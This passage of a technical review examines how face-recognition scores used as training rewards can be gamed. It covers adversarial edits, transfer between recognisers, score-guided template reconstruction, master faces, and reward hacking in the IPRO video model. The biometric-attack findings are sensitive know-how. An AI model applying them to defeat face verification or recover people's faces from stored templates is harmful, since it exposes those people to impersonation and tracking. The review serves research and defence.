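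| Edits | Pairs matched by attacked recognisers | Pairs matched by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97–100% | about 85% |
| StyleGAN, mildest | 81–93% | 65% |
| StyleGAN, strongest | 37–46% | 33% |
| Diffusion, strongest | 16–36% | 47% |

With the StyleGAN edits, people's ability to recognise the person fell at least as quickly as the recognisers' did. Most of the fall in the recognisers' scores followed a real loss of likeness, so it's misleading to call these edits adversarial in the sense used here. With the diffusion edits, the recognisers started out better than people but ended up much worse, so part of the fall in their scores doesn't match any loss of likeness that people saw.

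Further tests suggest the same division. Ordinary noise-removing filters, such as JPEG compression, restored at most 6 percentage points of the matches lost to StyleGAN edits, but up to 31.5 points of those lost to diffusion edits. The diffusion edits also contained more of the fine-grained change that people tend to miss. The main directions of the StyleGAN edits corresponded to visible properties such as skin age, lighting, head pose and face width.

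The program could make any change the generator could draw, and it searched only for the quickest way to lower the score. It found changes in age, pose and lighting. The recognisers are still sensitive to pose and lighting, which is why copying them raises the score, and this sensitivity is evidently large enough for an optimizer to find and use.

The comparison with people is limited because the participants were a convenience sample and both photograph collections consist largely of public figures, so familiarity with some of the faces may have affected the answers. Even so, it shows that a claim to have changed the score while preserving the identity needs to be supported by human judgements. Many attack papers support the claim that identity was preserved only with image-quality scores.

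### Why transfer is partial

Shapira and colleagues measure transfer by dividing an attack's success rate on the unseen model by its success rate on the attacked one, then averaging this ratio over all pairs of recognisers. A ratio of 1 means that the attack succeeds as often on the unseen model as on the attacked one. The table gives this ratio where the studies allow it.

| Study | Goal and type of change | Success on attacked model | Transfer ratio |
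|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Paik and colleagues | Impersonation, generated faces | 80–99.9% | 0.32–1.00 |
| Kim, Paik and colleagues | Evasion, noise, mostly white faces | 99.8% | 0.88 |
| Kim, Paik and colleagues | Evasion, noise, mostly non-white faces | 99.8% | 0.05 |
| Shapira and colleagues | Evasion, strongest StyleGAN edits | 54–63% | 0.76–0.86 |
| Shapira and colleagues | Evasion, strongest diffusion edits | 65–84% | 0.43–0.68 |

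The rows for Shapira and colleagues match the human judgements. Edits that changed the likeness transferred well, while those that relied partly on invisible noise transferred less well. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of shared adversarial features unless someone has checked that the likeness stayed the same.

For small changes, simple geometry explains why transfer is partial. Suppose an attack changes a picture in the direction that moves the score of recogniser A fastest. The effect on recogniser B, relative to the effect on A, is about

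$$\frac{\Delta s_B}{\Delta s_A}\approx\frac{\|\nabla s_B\|}{\|\nabla s_A\|}\,\cos\psi$$

where ψ is the angle between the two gradients. If the models are equally sensitive and their gradients are 60° apart, B's score moves half as far as A's. If the gradients are at right angles, it doesn't move at all. Two networks that have learned to rely on the same features have gradients that point in similar directions, and each network's quirks add a part that the other does not have.

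Success rates measure this only roughly, because they depend only on whether a score crossed a threshold. Suppose two equally sensitive recognisers, A and B, have gradients 60° apart and a threshold of 0.3, and a photograph starts at 0.6 on both. An attack that lowers A's score by 0.4 lowers B's by 0.2. The photograph ends at 0.2 on A and 0.4 on B, so the attack succeeds only on A. An attack twice as strong lowers the scores by 0.8 and 0.4, to −0.2 and 0.2, and succeeds on both. The transfer ratio rises from 0 to 1, even though B's score moved half as far as A's in both cases.

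The noise tests of Kim, Paik and colleagues showed something similar. On the collection of mostly white faces, weaker noise fooled the attacked model 26.4% of the time and the unseen one 6.3%, a ratio of 0.24. Stronger noise on the same models raised the ratio to 0.88. The ratio therefore depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the two recognisers, and a strong attack can hide how much of its effect failed to transfer. Comparing average scores on the two models, which many developers of generators already report, would be more informative than comparing pass rates.

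### What makes recognisers fail together

Training data seem to strongly affect whether an attack also fools an unseen model. Kim, Paik and colleagues ran the same noise attack on a second collection, FairFace, in which more than three quarters of the faces are non-white. The attack again almost always fooled the attacked model, but it fooled the unseen one only 5.3% of the time. More than 75% of the faces in a widely used public training set are white, and they argue that different recognisers represent common kinds of faces similarly but rare ones differently. The two collections differ in other respects, so the experiment does not isolate ethnicity as the cause. If this explanation is right, a held-out recogniser would detect model-specific gains more often for people underrepresented in the training data than for everyone else.

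Architecture also matters, at least for the less visible changes. One of the seven recognisers in the study by Shapira and colleagues is a transformer, which compares distant parts of an image. The others are convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbouring patches. In one collection, the transformer still matched 49% of pairs after diffusion edits made against it, and 90% to 97% after those made against the convolutional networks.

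The clearest figures on **the way a model learned** come from a neighbouring field. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied networks that tell real faces from synthetic ones. Developers usually build such a detector from a network already trained for either face recognition or the classification of everyday objects. In one set of the paper's results, attacks built on one detector succeeded against another in 33% of attempts when both had started from face recognition, and in 27% when both had started from object classification. When the starting points differed, the rates were 6% and 12%. The study tested detectors, not recognisers, and a second type of attack transferred about 12 percentage points better overall. Still, the pattern fits Li and colleagues' finding that non-robust features are tied to one way of training.

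The choice of loss probably has a similar effect, although none of these experiments varied the loss alone. Many modern recognisers share most of these features, including a margin loss like ArcFace's and training photographs of celebrities from the web. A held-out recogniser from the same family is a more lenient check than one with a different architecture, loss and training set. Attackers can also make the check more lenient by using several recognisers at once, as Wang, Lu and colleagues and Kwon and Zhang did. A developer who trains a generator against several recognisers may weaken the check in the same way, even without intending an attack.

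### From the screen to the camera

The attacks described so far all changed a digital file, but others use worn objects or projected light. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) reviews 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 on attacks that use printed stickers, glasses, hats and masks, or patterns of visible or infrared light.

Much of a digital attack is lost when it has to be worn in front of a camera. Faint noise across a whole image is hard to print accurately and hard for a camera to capture, and the wearer can't alter the background. The pattern also has to work in changing light and from different distances and angles. Physical attacks therefore use local patterns strong enough to survive these conditions, which generally makes them visible. People can see the sticker or glasses, but they still see the same person.

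The early evidence was also narrow. The survey cites 26 works for laboratory tests, in which researchers photographed people under controlled conditions and ran the pictures through a recogniser, but only four for tests on complete systems, such as phones, in uncontrolled surroundings. Most of the attacks targeted older, well-known recognisers, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues list transfer to unfamiliar systems as an unsolved problem.

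In a later test, *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) used an ArcFace recogniser to design patches for evasion, then filmed ten people indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. Surprisingly, FaceNet, which was not used to design the patches, misidentified them in 92% to 99%, a transfer ratio of about 1.4 to 1.5. The gap between two models can therefore be negative. FaceNet may be easier to disturb, since anything that covers part of a face tends to lower its score. Comparing the patch with a plain one of the same size and shape would separate the effect of the pattern from that of the covering.

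With an identity reward, the recogniser scores the generator's digital image directly, so even the faintest pattern reaches it intact.

### Photographs altered for privacy

Some of these attacks are designed to protect people who post photographs online and may want their friends, but not face-search services, to recognise them. A protective program has to lower a recogniser's score without changing the likeness, which is the reverse of a generator raising the score without changing the likeness. Users also care how their photographs look, so researchers in this area pay more attention than most to the appearance of the changes.

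Wang, Lu and colleagues began with the obvious objective, which uses a recogniser's score to move the picture toward the target person and away from the original one. They found that directly optimizing the move away from the original often left visible artifacts, particularly around the eyes and mouth. They replaced that part of the objective with a measure of difference taken from the diffusion model's internal features, and the faces looked more natural. They still used recognisers to move the picture toward the target.

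This result shows that a recogniser's gradient can visibly damage a picture even when a diffusion model generates it, and a developer using an identity reward would notice such damage. But the artifacts came mainly from pushing a face away from a person, whereas an identity reward pulls a face toward one. The final method kept the pull, and its pictures scored best on image quality among the methods compared and still fooled unseen recognisers most of the time, so a lack of artifacts doesn't prove that a gain is genuine.

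Optimizing harder for the score did make the pictures worse. When Wang, Lu and colleagues applied the guidance from the start of generation, success rose but the faces became distorted, so they confined it to the later steps. Kwon and Zhang found a similar trade-off with make-up, where stronger optimization improved evasion but reduced image quality. In *Flux-Guard*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still describe limited transfer between recognisers and noticeable artifacts as weaknesses of earlier privacy edits.

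The protection also has to last, because a photograph stays as it is once it is online, while the operator of a face-search service can replace the recogniser at any time. Kwon and Zhang leave protection against evolving recognisers to future work. Tests by Shapira and colleagues suggest that protection can disappear quickly. In one collection, a recogniser matched 38% of pairs after the strongest diffusion edits. When they retrained it to withstand altered faces, it matched 89% of pairs with edits made against its earlier version. New edits made against the retrained version reduced this to 50%, but nobody can apply them to a photograph that somebody else has already copied.

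At that strength of editing, people matched only 47% of pairs across the two collections. The retrained recogniser could apparently identify faces that many people could not, which is the opposite of what a user of such protection would want. It also means the edits left enough of the person in the picture for a recogniser to use, and that the earlier version's low score was a poor measure of how much was left.

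Protection against image generators has similarly become less effective as the tools have changed. Earlier methods added noise to photographs so that a generator fine-tuned on them would fail to learn the person's face. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this noise loses much of its effect against newer tools, which use a ready-made encoder to extract the identity from a single photograph instead of fine-tuning. The paper's own method therefore targets both the encoding step and the generation that follows, using FaceNet and a general-purpose image model as stand-ins for encoders that cannot be known in advance.

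## Searches and reconstructions guided by match scores

Many laboratory attacks use a recogniser's gradients, but a program can also raise a match score using only the scores it receives. Some reinforcement-learning methods train generators under the same restriction, so early research on score-only searches is relevant to identity rewards.

### The first searches

The simplest search of this kind is hill climbing, in which a program changes a sample slightly, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. Soutar and colleagues described it in 1999, and *Hill-climbing and brute-force attacks on biometric systems* (Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) lists Soutar among those who studied it on fingerprint systems.

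*Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates* (Adler, 2003) pointed out that a match score shows how close a wrong attempt came, whereas a well-designed password check shows only whether an attempt is right. The paper challenged vendors' claim at the time that nobody could recreate an image from a template, the stored summary of a sample that corresponds to today's embedding. If that claim were true, a template would be as anonymous as a scrambled password. Encrypting the template doesn't hide how close an attempt came as long as the system returns scores.

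In Adler's example, the search began with a photograph that looked quite unlike the target. The score rose from 0.72, which on that recogniser indicated very dissimilar people, to 0.94, which indicated a very probable match. In another study, Adler (2003) tested three commercial recognisers, starting from ten different faces, and every resulting picture could pass as the target at a false match rate of 0.1%. *On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* (Galbally, McCool and colleagues, 2010) reports breaking into more than 85% of the attacked accounts on two other face systems.

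The searches improved likeness only in part, correcting the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth but leaving the hair, ears and lower face almost as they were in the starting picture. Adler suggests that the templates probably did not encode those parts. The leaking jawlines in face swapping follow the same pattern.

Adler also averaged the ten results for one target. The average was blurred and looked too young, but Adler judged it to have a "surprisingly good resemblance" to the person. No panel of raters assessed the resemblance. All ten pictures already had passing scores, so the averaging probably cancelled some errors that had not kept the individual pictures from passing.

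### Coarser scores as a remedy

The BioAPI consortium, which published a specification for biometric software, recommended in 2001 that systems return scores only in discrete steps. Most small changes to a picture would then leave the score unchanged, so the score could not guide the search. According to slides by Adler (2004), the specification claimed that this "eliminates this method of attack".

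*Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) adapted a search guided by match scores to work with rounded scores, and tested it on five target faces with a commercial recogniser. Adler converted each score into a confidence, the probability that two pictures with that score show the same person. The search began at a confidence of 0.229 and reached 0.998 with practically unrounded scores. With the coarsest rounding, where one step could change the confidence by as much as 10.6 percentage points, it still reached 0.978.

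Coarser score steps did slow the search, and the picture from the coarsest setting would not have matched at a false match rate of 1%. Each run also needed 135,000 comparisons, far more than a system with a limit on attempts would allow. But coarse scores are also less useful to legitimate software, and Adler expected a better search method to get better results from them.

A bare yes or no is as coarse as an answer can get. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, showed that even these answers are enough to recover a person's embedding almost exactly. The embeddings that a system accepts surround the person's own, so the boundary between acceptance and rejection depends on where that embedding lies. In a later paper, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*,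 compared the number of attempts needed to bring the error below 1% of the system's threshold:

| Answers from the system | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Full scores | about 50 |
| Yes or no, with help from a face generator | about 2,000 |
| Yes or no only | more than 10,000 |

Withholding the score therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about 200 but does not make the attack impossible. These figures apply to an attacker who can run the recogniser and submit any embedding directly, as often as needed. A phone that accepts only camera images and locks after a few failures does not meet those conditions. A developer training a generator, however, can usually request as many scores as the computing budget allows. Rounding an identity reward or hiding the recogniser's gradients would therefore probably slow reward hacking but not prevent it.

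### Master faces

A master face is a single synthetic face that a recogniser matches to many people. The idea came from fingerprints, where researchers had generated prints that matched many users of the small sensors on phones. For faces, two groups searched the output of the face generator StyleGAN for pictures that scored well against a whole collection of people.

No one looks like a fifth of the population, so most of the matches for a master face that matches that many people must come from something other than likeness. Master faces therefore show that a search can raise match scores without increasing likeness, even while a generator prior keeps the images realistic.

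Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf reported in 2021 that a single "master face" could match more than 20% of the people in their database, at a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) summarizes these results. A master face still matched 17% to 22% of the people in tests that excluded those used in the search. Those tests used three older recognisers, and each search had optimized its faces for the same recogniser that was used to test them.

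Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested a wider range of combinations of recognisers and photograph collections. In one, a master face raised the false match rate on the recogniser used in the search from 3.3% for ordinary strangers to 34.7%. They set their thresholds where false matches and false rejections are about equally common, which is much looser than allowing 1 false match in 1,000. They counted an attack as successful if the master face matched more often than ordinary strangers did. Master faces from searches with one recogniser and one collection succeeded in 9 of 12 tests on that same recogniser and collection. On recognisers that differed in both architecture and training data, they succeeded in 2 of 24 tests with the same collection and 1 of 48 with others.

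Master faces, each of which matches many people, may lie in dense areas, where a recogniser puts many people's embeddings close together. The faces found by searching fit this explanation. Searches on a recogniser trained with one set of photographs produced faces of elderly men, while searches on the same design trained with another set produced faces of boys. Both sets contained few old or young people, so the recognisers may separate such people poorly.

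The gains also didn't depend on faint noise. Nguyen and colleagues printed two master faces or showed them on a laptop screen, then photographed the results. In 19 of 24 tests, the new photographs still matched more often than ordinary strangers' faces do. A camera could therefore capture whatever raised the score, and people could probably see it too, though they would not see it as a resemblance to everyone the face matched.

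### The test on six other recognisers

Terhörst and colleagues tested the published faces from both groups on six newer recognisers that neither search had used, with photographs of more than 8,000 people. They measured identity coverage, the average share of people that a master face matches in at least one photograph. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, coverage was between 0.01% and 0.31%, compared with the earlier 17% to 22%. About 0.1% of comparisons between strangers match at that threshold, so the master faces did about as well as an ordinary face would. Their scores also closely resembled those of strangers across the whole range.

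One of the three collections was LFW, a standard set of web photographs that both groups had used heavily in their searches, but the master faces did no better on it than on the other two. Terhörst and colleagues concluded that the earlier success came from optimizing for a particular recogniser rather than for particular people.

The six recognisers in their experiment were better as well as unfamiliar, so older unfamiliar recognisers might have matched the master faces more often. The results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest the difference would be limited, since few of their attacks transferred to older models either. In one of the exceptions, a master face raised the false match rate of an ArcFace recogniser not used in the search to 26%, although the threshold was so loose that the rate was already 12%.

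The main lesson for identity rewards is that a realistic picture can have a large score gain that disappears on another recogniser. In this case a held-out recogniser was a good check. It was a much weaker check on the faces generated by Kim, Paik and colleagues, many of which still matched their targets on unseen models. One possible reason is that each of those faces imitated one person, and different recognisers may respond similarly to many of that person's features. A master face depends on where a recogniser's embeddings are crowded, which may vary more between models.

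### Face capacity

Terhörst and colleagues also asked how well master faces could work against an ideal recogniser. They treated each person as a point on a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, with two points matching if they are at most *r* apart. An ideal recogniser places every two people more than *r* apart.

The face capacity *N* is the largest number of people who fit on the sphere under that condition. The maximum coverage *N*ₘ is the largest number who can lie within *r* of one master face while remaining more than *r* from each other. The largest possible share of identities that a master face could match is then

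$$\eta(r,d)=\frac{N_m(r,d)}{N(r,d)}$$

With *r* = 0.4, the best master face covers 12.5% of identities on a circle and 7.5% on an ordinary sphere. The share keeps falling as dimensions are added, because each one leaves more room outside the region that the face matches.

Terhörst and colleagues calculated capacity and coverage for 3 to 10 dimensions and fitted curves to the results. For the recognisers in their experiment, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponded to *r* = 1.18, or a similarity score of about 0.30. At this threshold, the fitted capacity grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each added dimension, while the fitted coverage grows only with the cube of the number of dimensions. If the curves are extended to the 128 or 512 dimensions of real embeddings, coverage is a negligible share of capacity.

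This is a very long extrapolation from ten dimensions, and Terhörst and colleagues recommend using it only for a general idea of magnitude. The assumption of perfect separation is a bigger limitation. If master faces work because a recogniser separates some people badly, this assumption rules out the weakness from the start. The argument gives reason to expect that better recognisers will be harder to fool in this way, but it can't show how vulnerable a real one is.

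A master face is sure to match only a small share of people if their embeddings are spread widely over the sphere as well as separated from each other. The capacity is the number of people who could fit on the sphere, not the number who exist. By the fitted formula, a master face in 512 dimensions could cover more than four million perfectly separated people at this threshold, far more than any of the test collections contains. If the embeddings of everyone in a collection lay in one region, a single face could match them all.

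### From an embedding back to a face

Reconstruction is the attempt to recover a real person's face from their embedding. The result depends heavily on how the program makes pictures. If it can change every pixel freely, it tends to produce noise, as Kaur and colleagues found with ordinary image classifiers. Adler encountered a simpler version of this problem in 2003, when the search worked well with eigenfaces, which are smooth patterns of variation among real faces, but not with building blocks that had abrupt edges.

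Arc2Face is a diffusion model that generates portraits from an ArcFace embedding and no other information about the person. To build it, Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024), in *Arc2Face*, retrained a general image generator on about 21 million photographs of a million people, followed by two smaller sets of high-quality portraits. The model learned what people with a given embedding look like from the ordinary generation loss, without an identity reward. (Identity rewards did have an indirect influence, because the program that sharpened the training photographs had itself learned with an identity loss.)

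*Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) used Arc2Face to reconstruct faces from the embeddings of six other recognisers. It also tested older methods, including two that search StyleGAN's output for a face whose embedding matches the original. The table shows how often each recogniser accepted reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings as the right person on LFW, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The first column of figures gives the acceptance rate for pairs of real photographs of the same person.

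| Tested on | Real photographs | Arc2Face | StyleGAN, genetic search | StyleGAN, simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (source of the embeddings) | 96% | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| ElasticFace | 95% | 92% | 50% | 29% |
| Swin | 88% | 87% | 41% | 21% |
| HRNet | 78% | 76% | 25% | 10% |
| AttentionNet | 73% | 73% | 24% | 10% |
| RepVGG | 58% | 53% | 14% | 4% |

The StyleGAN searches succeeded fairly often on ArcFace but much less often on every other model. The Arc2Face reconstructions passed almost as often as real photographs on every recogniser. Both kinds of method produce realistic faces, so realism doesn't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the searches were guided only by the match with an embedding and could exploit any quirk that improved it, while Arc2Face was trained on photographs of real people.

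The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the amount of training data also matters. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues found that an early version of their model reproduced identity much less well when they trained it on 70,000 portraits instead of millions of photographs. A weaker generator prior may also have limited the StyleGAN searches.

In their earlier paper, Rahimi and colleagues used the simulated-annealing method to turn recovered embeddings into pictures, and it transferred better there. They tested the pictures against the original photograph and another one, with the original recogniser and a different one. These are the acceptance rates at a false match rate of 0.1%:

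| Embedding from | Same photograph, same recogniser | Other photograph, same recogniser | Same photograph, other recogniser | Other photograph, other recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99% | 77% | 69% | 55% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 95% | 49% | 34% |

Few studies separate the effects of changing the photograph and changing the recogniser this clearly. For pictures made from ArcFace embeddings, changing the photograph lowered the match rate by 22 percentage points, and changing the recogniser lowered it by 30. For FaceNet, almost all of the loss came from changing the recogniser. Not all of the loss is evidence of copying or adversarial features, because real photographs of the same person also sometimes fail to match. Even so, a developer who checked only the first column would conclude that reconstruction was practically perfect.

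### How much likeness an embedding holds

The only information Arc2Face receives about a person is an embedding of 512 numbers. Any resemblance in its pictures beyond what faces have in common must therefore come from the embedding, so the embedding contains at least as much of the person's likeness as people see in the pictures.

That minimum seems to be substantial. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues used their model, Arc2Face, to generate pictures from the embeddings of 500 faces that were not in its training data. The pictures had an average similarity of 0.74 to the original faces and 0.37 to the most similar face in the training photographs, so the model was not simply reproducing a training face. In a test with real faces, a second recogniser, AdaFace, gave similar results. The researchers also asked 50 people which of two pictures looked more like the original face, regardless of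 quality. The participants strongly preferred Arc2Face to InstantID, the next best method by similarity score. This supports the scores' ranking of the two methods, but it doesn't show how often people would recognise someone from an Arc2Face picture.

A similarity of 0.74 is well above the average for two real photographs of one person in the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, though that benchmark used different pictures. The score may be high partly because an embedding retains traces of the particular photograph it came from. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues found that averaging embeddings from several photographs of a person could slightly improve the resemblance, which they attribute to leftover information about expression and appearance. Still, Arc2Face's pictures varied more in pose and expression than those of the six other methods in the comparison, so it did not simply copy the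 original.

The generated faces can also be used to train recognisers. A recogniser trained on half a million Arc2Face pictures of invented people was right on 91.7% of pairs of real photographs, averaged over five standard tests. One trained on about as many real photographs reached 94.6%. Most of the information a recogniser needs is therefore preserved when a face is converted to an embedding and back to an image. That information may not be visible to people, because networks can also learn from features that people miss, as Ilyas and colleagues showed.

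Different recognisers seem to store much the same information. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues needed only a linear transformation to convert another model's embeddings into the form that Arc2Face accepts. This similarity may help explain why true likeness transfers so well between recognisers, and it also gives adversarial features a way to transfer.

Estimates of how much detail an embedding holds differ widely. When Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues kept fewer than 300 to 400 of the main directions in which embeddings vary, Arc2Face's pictures became noticeably distorted. In the later study, Rahimi and colleagues recovered whole embeddings from about 50 well-chosen scores, which is possible only if those embeddings varied in roughly 50 directions. The two groups used different ArcFace networks, so the amount of detail may depend a good deal on the network.

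Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report reconstructions with the wrong age and sometimes the wrong ethnicity, and the method struggled with extreme poses and expressions. They suggest that embeddings may not capture enough detail about some of these attributes. If an embedding holds little information about age, the generator has to fill in a plausible one. On AgeDB, which shows people at different ages, other recognisers accepted 68% to 81% of the reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings, compared with 94% to 98% of pairs of real photographs.

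## Training experiments: image generators rewarded by a recognition model

Attacks and reconstructions show how far a match score can rise when someone searches for a high one, but true likeness could account for much more of the gain when developers train with an identity reward. The best evidence comes from experiments where researchers changed the reward or removed a safeguard, then measured something other than the score used in training.

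### Training a video generator on ArcFace scores

An image-to-video model takes one picture as the first frame and generates the frames that follow. When the face is small and the person moves a lot, errors build up from frame to frame until the face no longer looks like the person. IPRO, a method by Shen and colleagues, uses an identity reward to prevent this.

In each training step, the model generates a whole video from random noise, as it does in normal use. Ordinary fine-tuning instead adds noise to a real video and trains the model to remove it, so the model isn't trained to correct errors that build up during its own generation. ArcFace compares the faces in the generated video with those in a real video of the same person. The program then traces the score back through the last four denoising steps to calculate how to change the model's weights. Stopping there saves memory, and the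 last steps settle most of the fine detail, which Shen and colleagues consider decisive for identity. Tracing back through four steps gave a similarity of 0.694, compared with 0.659 for one step, and a fifth step added only 0.002. Faint adversarial patterns are also fine detail, so the method trains the model at the stage where such patterns would be easiest to add.

IPRO has two safeguards against reward hacking. One is a pool of reference frames: the reward for a generated frame is its average similarity to every frame of the real video. If all embeddings have length 1, this average simplifies to

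$$\frac1F\sum_{j=1}^{F}\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf e_j=\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf m,\qquad \mathbf m=\frac1F\sum_{j=1}^{F}\mathbf e_j$$

where **e** is the embedding of the generated frame, **e**ⱼ are those of the *F* real frames, and **m** is their average. The reward is highest when **e** points in the direction of **m**, so the model does best by aiming for the average of the person's frames. Suppose the real video has two frames whose embeddings are 60° apart. A copy of either one scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, while a face halfway between them scores cos 30°, or 0.87.

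This protection is limited because frames from one video usually share their lighting, hairstyle and camera, so the average retains those features. An adversarial pattern could also push the embedding toward **m**.

The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the original model. At each traced step, the network predicts a velocity *v*, the direction in which the unfinished video *x*ₜ should change. The penalty adds up the squared differences between the predictions of the model in training and those of the original:

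$$D=\sum_{t=1}^{K}w_t\,\bigl\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\bigr\|^2$$

*K* is the number of traced steps, and *w*ₜ sets how much each step counts. The sum is a form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty restrains every change to the model, whether or not it improves likeness.

Shen and colleagues trained the model for only 100 steps of 64 videos each. They kept clips in which no face was larger than 100 by 100 pixels, which is smaller than the crop ArcFace works on. They measured the similarity between each generated frame and the input picture on 600 test scenes with small faces. The similarity rose from 0.477 to 0.696 for their own video model, from 0.379 to 0.546 for the smaller version of the public model Wan 2.2, and from 0.578 to 0.694 for the larger version, A14B.

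Other ways of training A14B for identity gave smaller gains. When Shen and colleagues added the similarity score as a loss during ordinary fine-tuning, similarity reached 0.639. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses only final scores, reached 0.633. It generates several videos for one prompt and reinforces the better ones, but videos that start from the same picture are too alike to give it much to compare. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, reached 0.628. A generator therefore learns to raise the score much faster when the program can compute gradients through the recogniser. Shen and colleagues don't report how often these other methods led to reward hacking, so it's unclear whether they were safer.

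### What happens without the safeguards

A frozen face would do very well on this test, because the test compares every frame with the video's starting picture. Shen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can analyse video, to check for this kind of reward hacking. They asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the face stayed too close to the first frame. They told the model to consider whether expressions changed naturally, whether the face looked frozen, whether its movement suited the scene, and whether there were visible signs of blending, warping or smoothing.

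The flags therefore measure stiff faces and visible damage, but not adversarial features, which a vision-language model would probably miss just as people do. Shen and colleagues also don't report how well the flags agree with human judgements. The vision-language model flagged 7% of the videos from the original A14B, which had not been trained on the reward, so this rate is a baseline for the others.

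| Version of A14B | Penalty weight ÷ reward weight | Similarity to input picture | Videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.578 | 7% |
| Both safeguards, strong penalty | 100 | 0.637 | 9% |
| Both safeguards, as published | 10 | 0.694 | 10% |
| Both safeguards, weak penalty | 1 | 0.722 | 52% |
| No penalty | 0 | 0.754 | 58% |
| No pool of frames | 10 | 0.739 | 52% |

The two models without a safeguard had the highest similarity, and the model flagged more than half of their videos. In one example, the person was supposed to open their eyes. The published version produced the movement, while the faces from the other two stayed rigid.

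Most of the increase in flagged videos came with a small gain in similarity. From the original model to the published version, similarity rose by 0.116 and the flagged share by 3 percentage points. Weakening the penalty from 10 to 1 raised similarity by another 0.027 and the flagged share by another 42 points. These are separate training runs, so they don't show how the two measures change during a single run. A developer looking only at similarity scores would have missed the jump in flags and picked the version with the most flagged videos.

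The published version kept about two thirds of the gain that the model achieved without a penalty (0.116 of 0.176). The lost third may not all have been copying, because the penalty also blocks useful changes. With the strong penalty, the model lost half of the published version's gain and had only one percentage point fewer flagged videos, so most of what it lost was probably not stiffness. The two thirds that remained may not all be likeness either, because the published version may still copy features that the prompt didn't mention, such as lighting. The amount of movement fell slightly on all three video models, by 7% on Shen and colleagues' own and by 1% to 2% on the two versions of Wan 2.2, which could be a mild form of the same problem.

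### How much of the published gain is likeness

Shen and colleagues also scored the A14B videos with CurricularFace, a recogniser they had not used in training. The average score rose from 0.581 for the original model to 0.699 for the published version, a gain of 0.118, slightly more than the 0.116 with ArcFace. Unlike the gains from most of the noise attacks and from the master faces, this one did not shrink on a second recogniser, so quirks of one ArcFace network probably contributed little.

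The result doesn't rule out copying. It also doesn't rule out shared adversarial features, since CurricularFace has a margin loss much like ArcFace's.

The CurricularFace comparison covers only the original model and the published version. It leaves out the two models without a safeguard, which had the largest gains and the most flagged videos. Their additional gains of 0.045 and 0.060 would probably also appear in CurricularFace scores, because a frozen face matches its own first frame on any recogniser. If so, the most heavily hacked models would also have passed a check with a held-out recogniser.

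In another experiment, they replaced ArcFace in the reward with CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and the ArcFace score still rose from 0.578 to 0.610. This gain of 0.032 is just over a quarter of the gain with the ArcFace reward, and it cannot come from exploiting patterns specific to ArcFace, because ArcFace was not in the reward. The other three quarters did not necessarily come from exploiting ArcFace either, since CLIP was not trained to tell people apart and so gives a weaker signal about identity.

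Shen and colleagues also asked 96 volunteers to compare videos made from 50 of the test pictures. The volunteers saw the input picture and two videos in random order, one from the original model and one from IPRO. They chose the better video for identity, visual quality, match with the text and amount of motion, or said they had no preference. They favoured IPRO on identity both when the original model was Shen and colleagues' own and when it was Wan 2.2, and rated the videos about equally on the other three criteria.

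The motion rating suggests that IPRO did not win on identity by holding the face still. The judges evidently saw at least part of the identity gain, but they had only the input picture to compare against, so they could also have rewarded copying. They confirmed that the published version improves on the original. But they did not see videos from the models without a safeguard, so nobody has asked them whether videos scoring 0.754 look any more like the person than videos scoring 0.694.

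### Better scores with worse geometry

Face restoration allows a stricter test than video generation because the output can be compared with the original photograph. Researchers blur and compress a sharp photograph and train a generator to recover it. They can then measure how far the eyes, nose and mouth in the result are from their positions in the original, without using face embeddings.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LAFR*, trained a restoration model with several combinations of losses. All included a restoration loss that compares the result with the original photograph. Some added an identity loss, which compares embeddings from a CLIP image encoder, or a structure loss, which compares estimates of the face's 3D shape. One run used ArcFace instead of CLIP for the identity loss. The table gives the average angle between the ArcFace embeddings of the restored and original faces,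 where lower is better, and the error in facial landmark positions.

| Losses added to the restoration loss | ArcFace angle | Landmark error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.13° | 2.841 |
| Structure | 46.42° | 2.797 |
| CLIP identity | 44.87° | 2.821 |
| CLIP identity and structure | 42.45° | 2.750 |
| ArcFace identity in place of CLIP | 38.42° | 2.895 |

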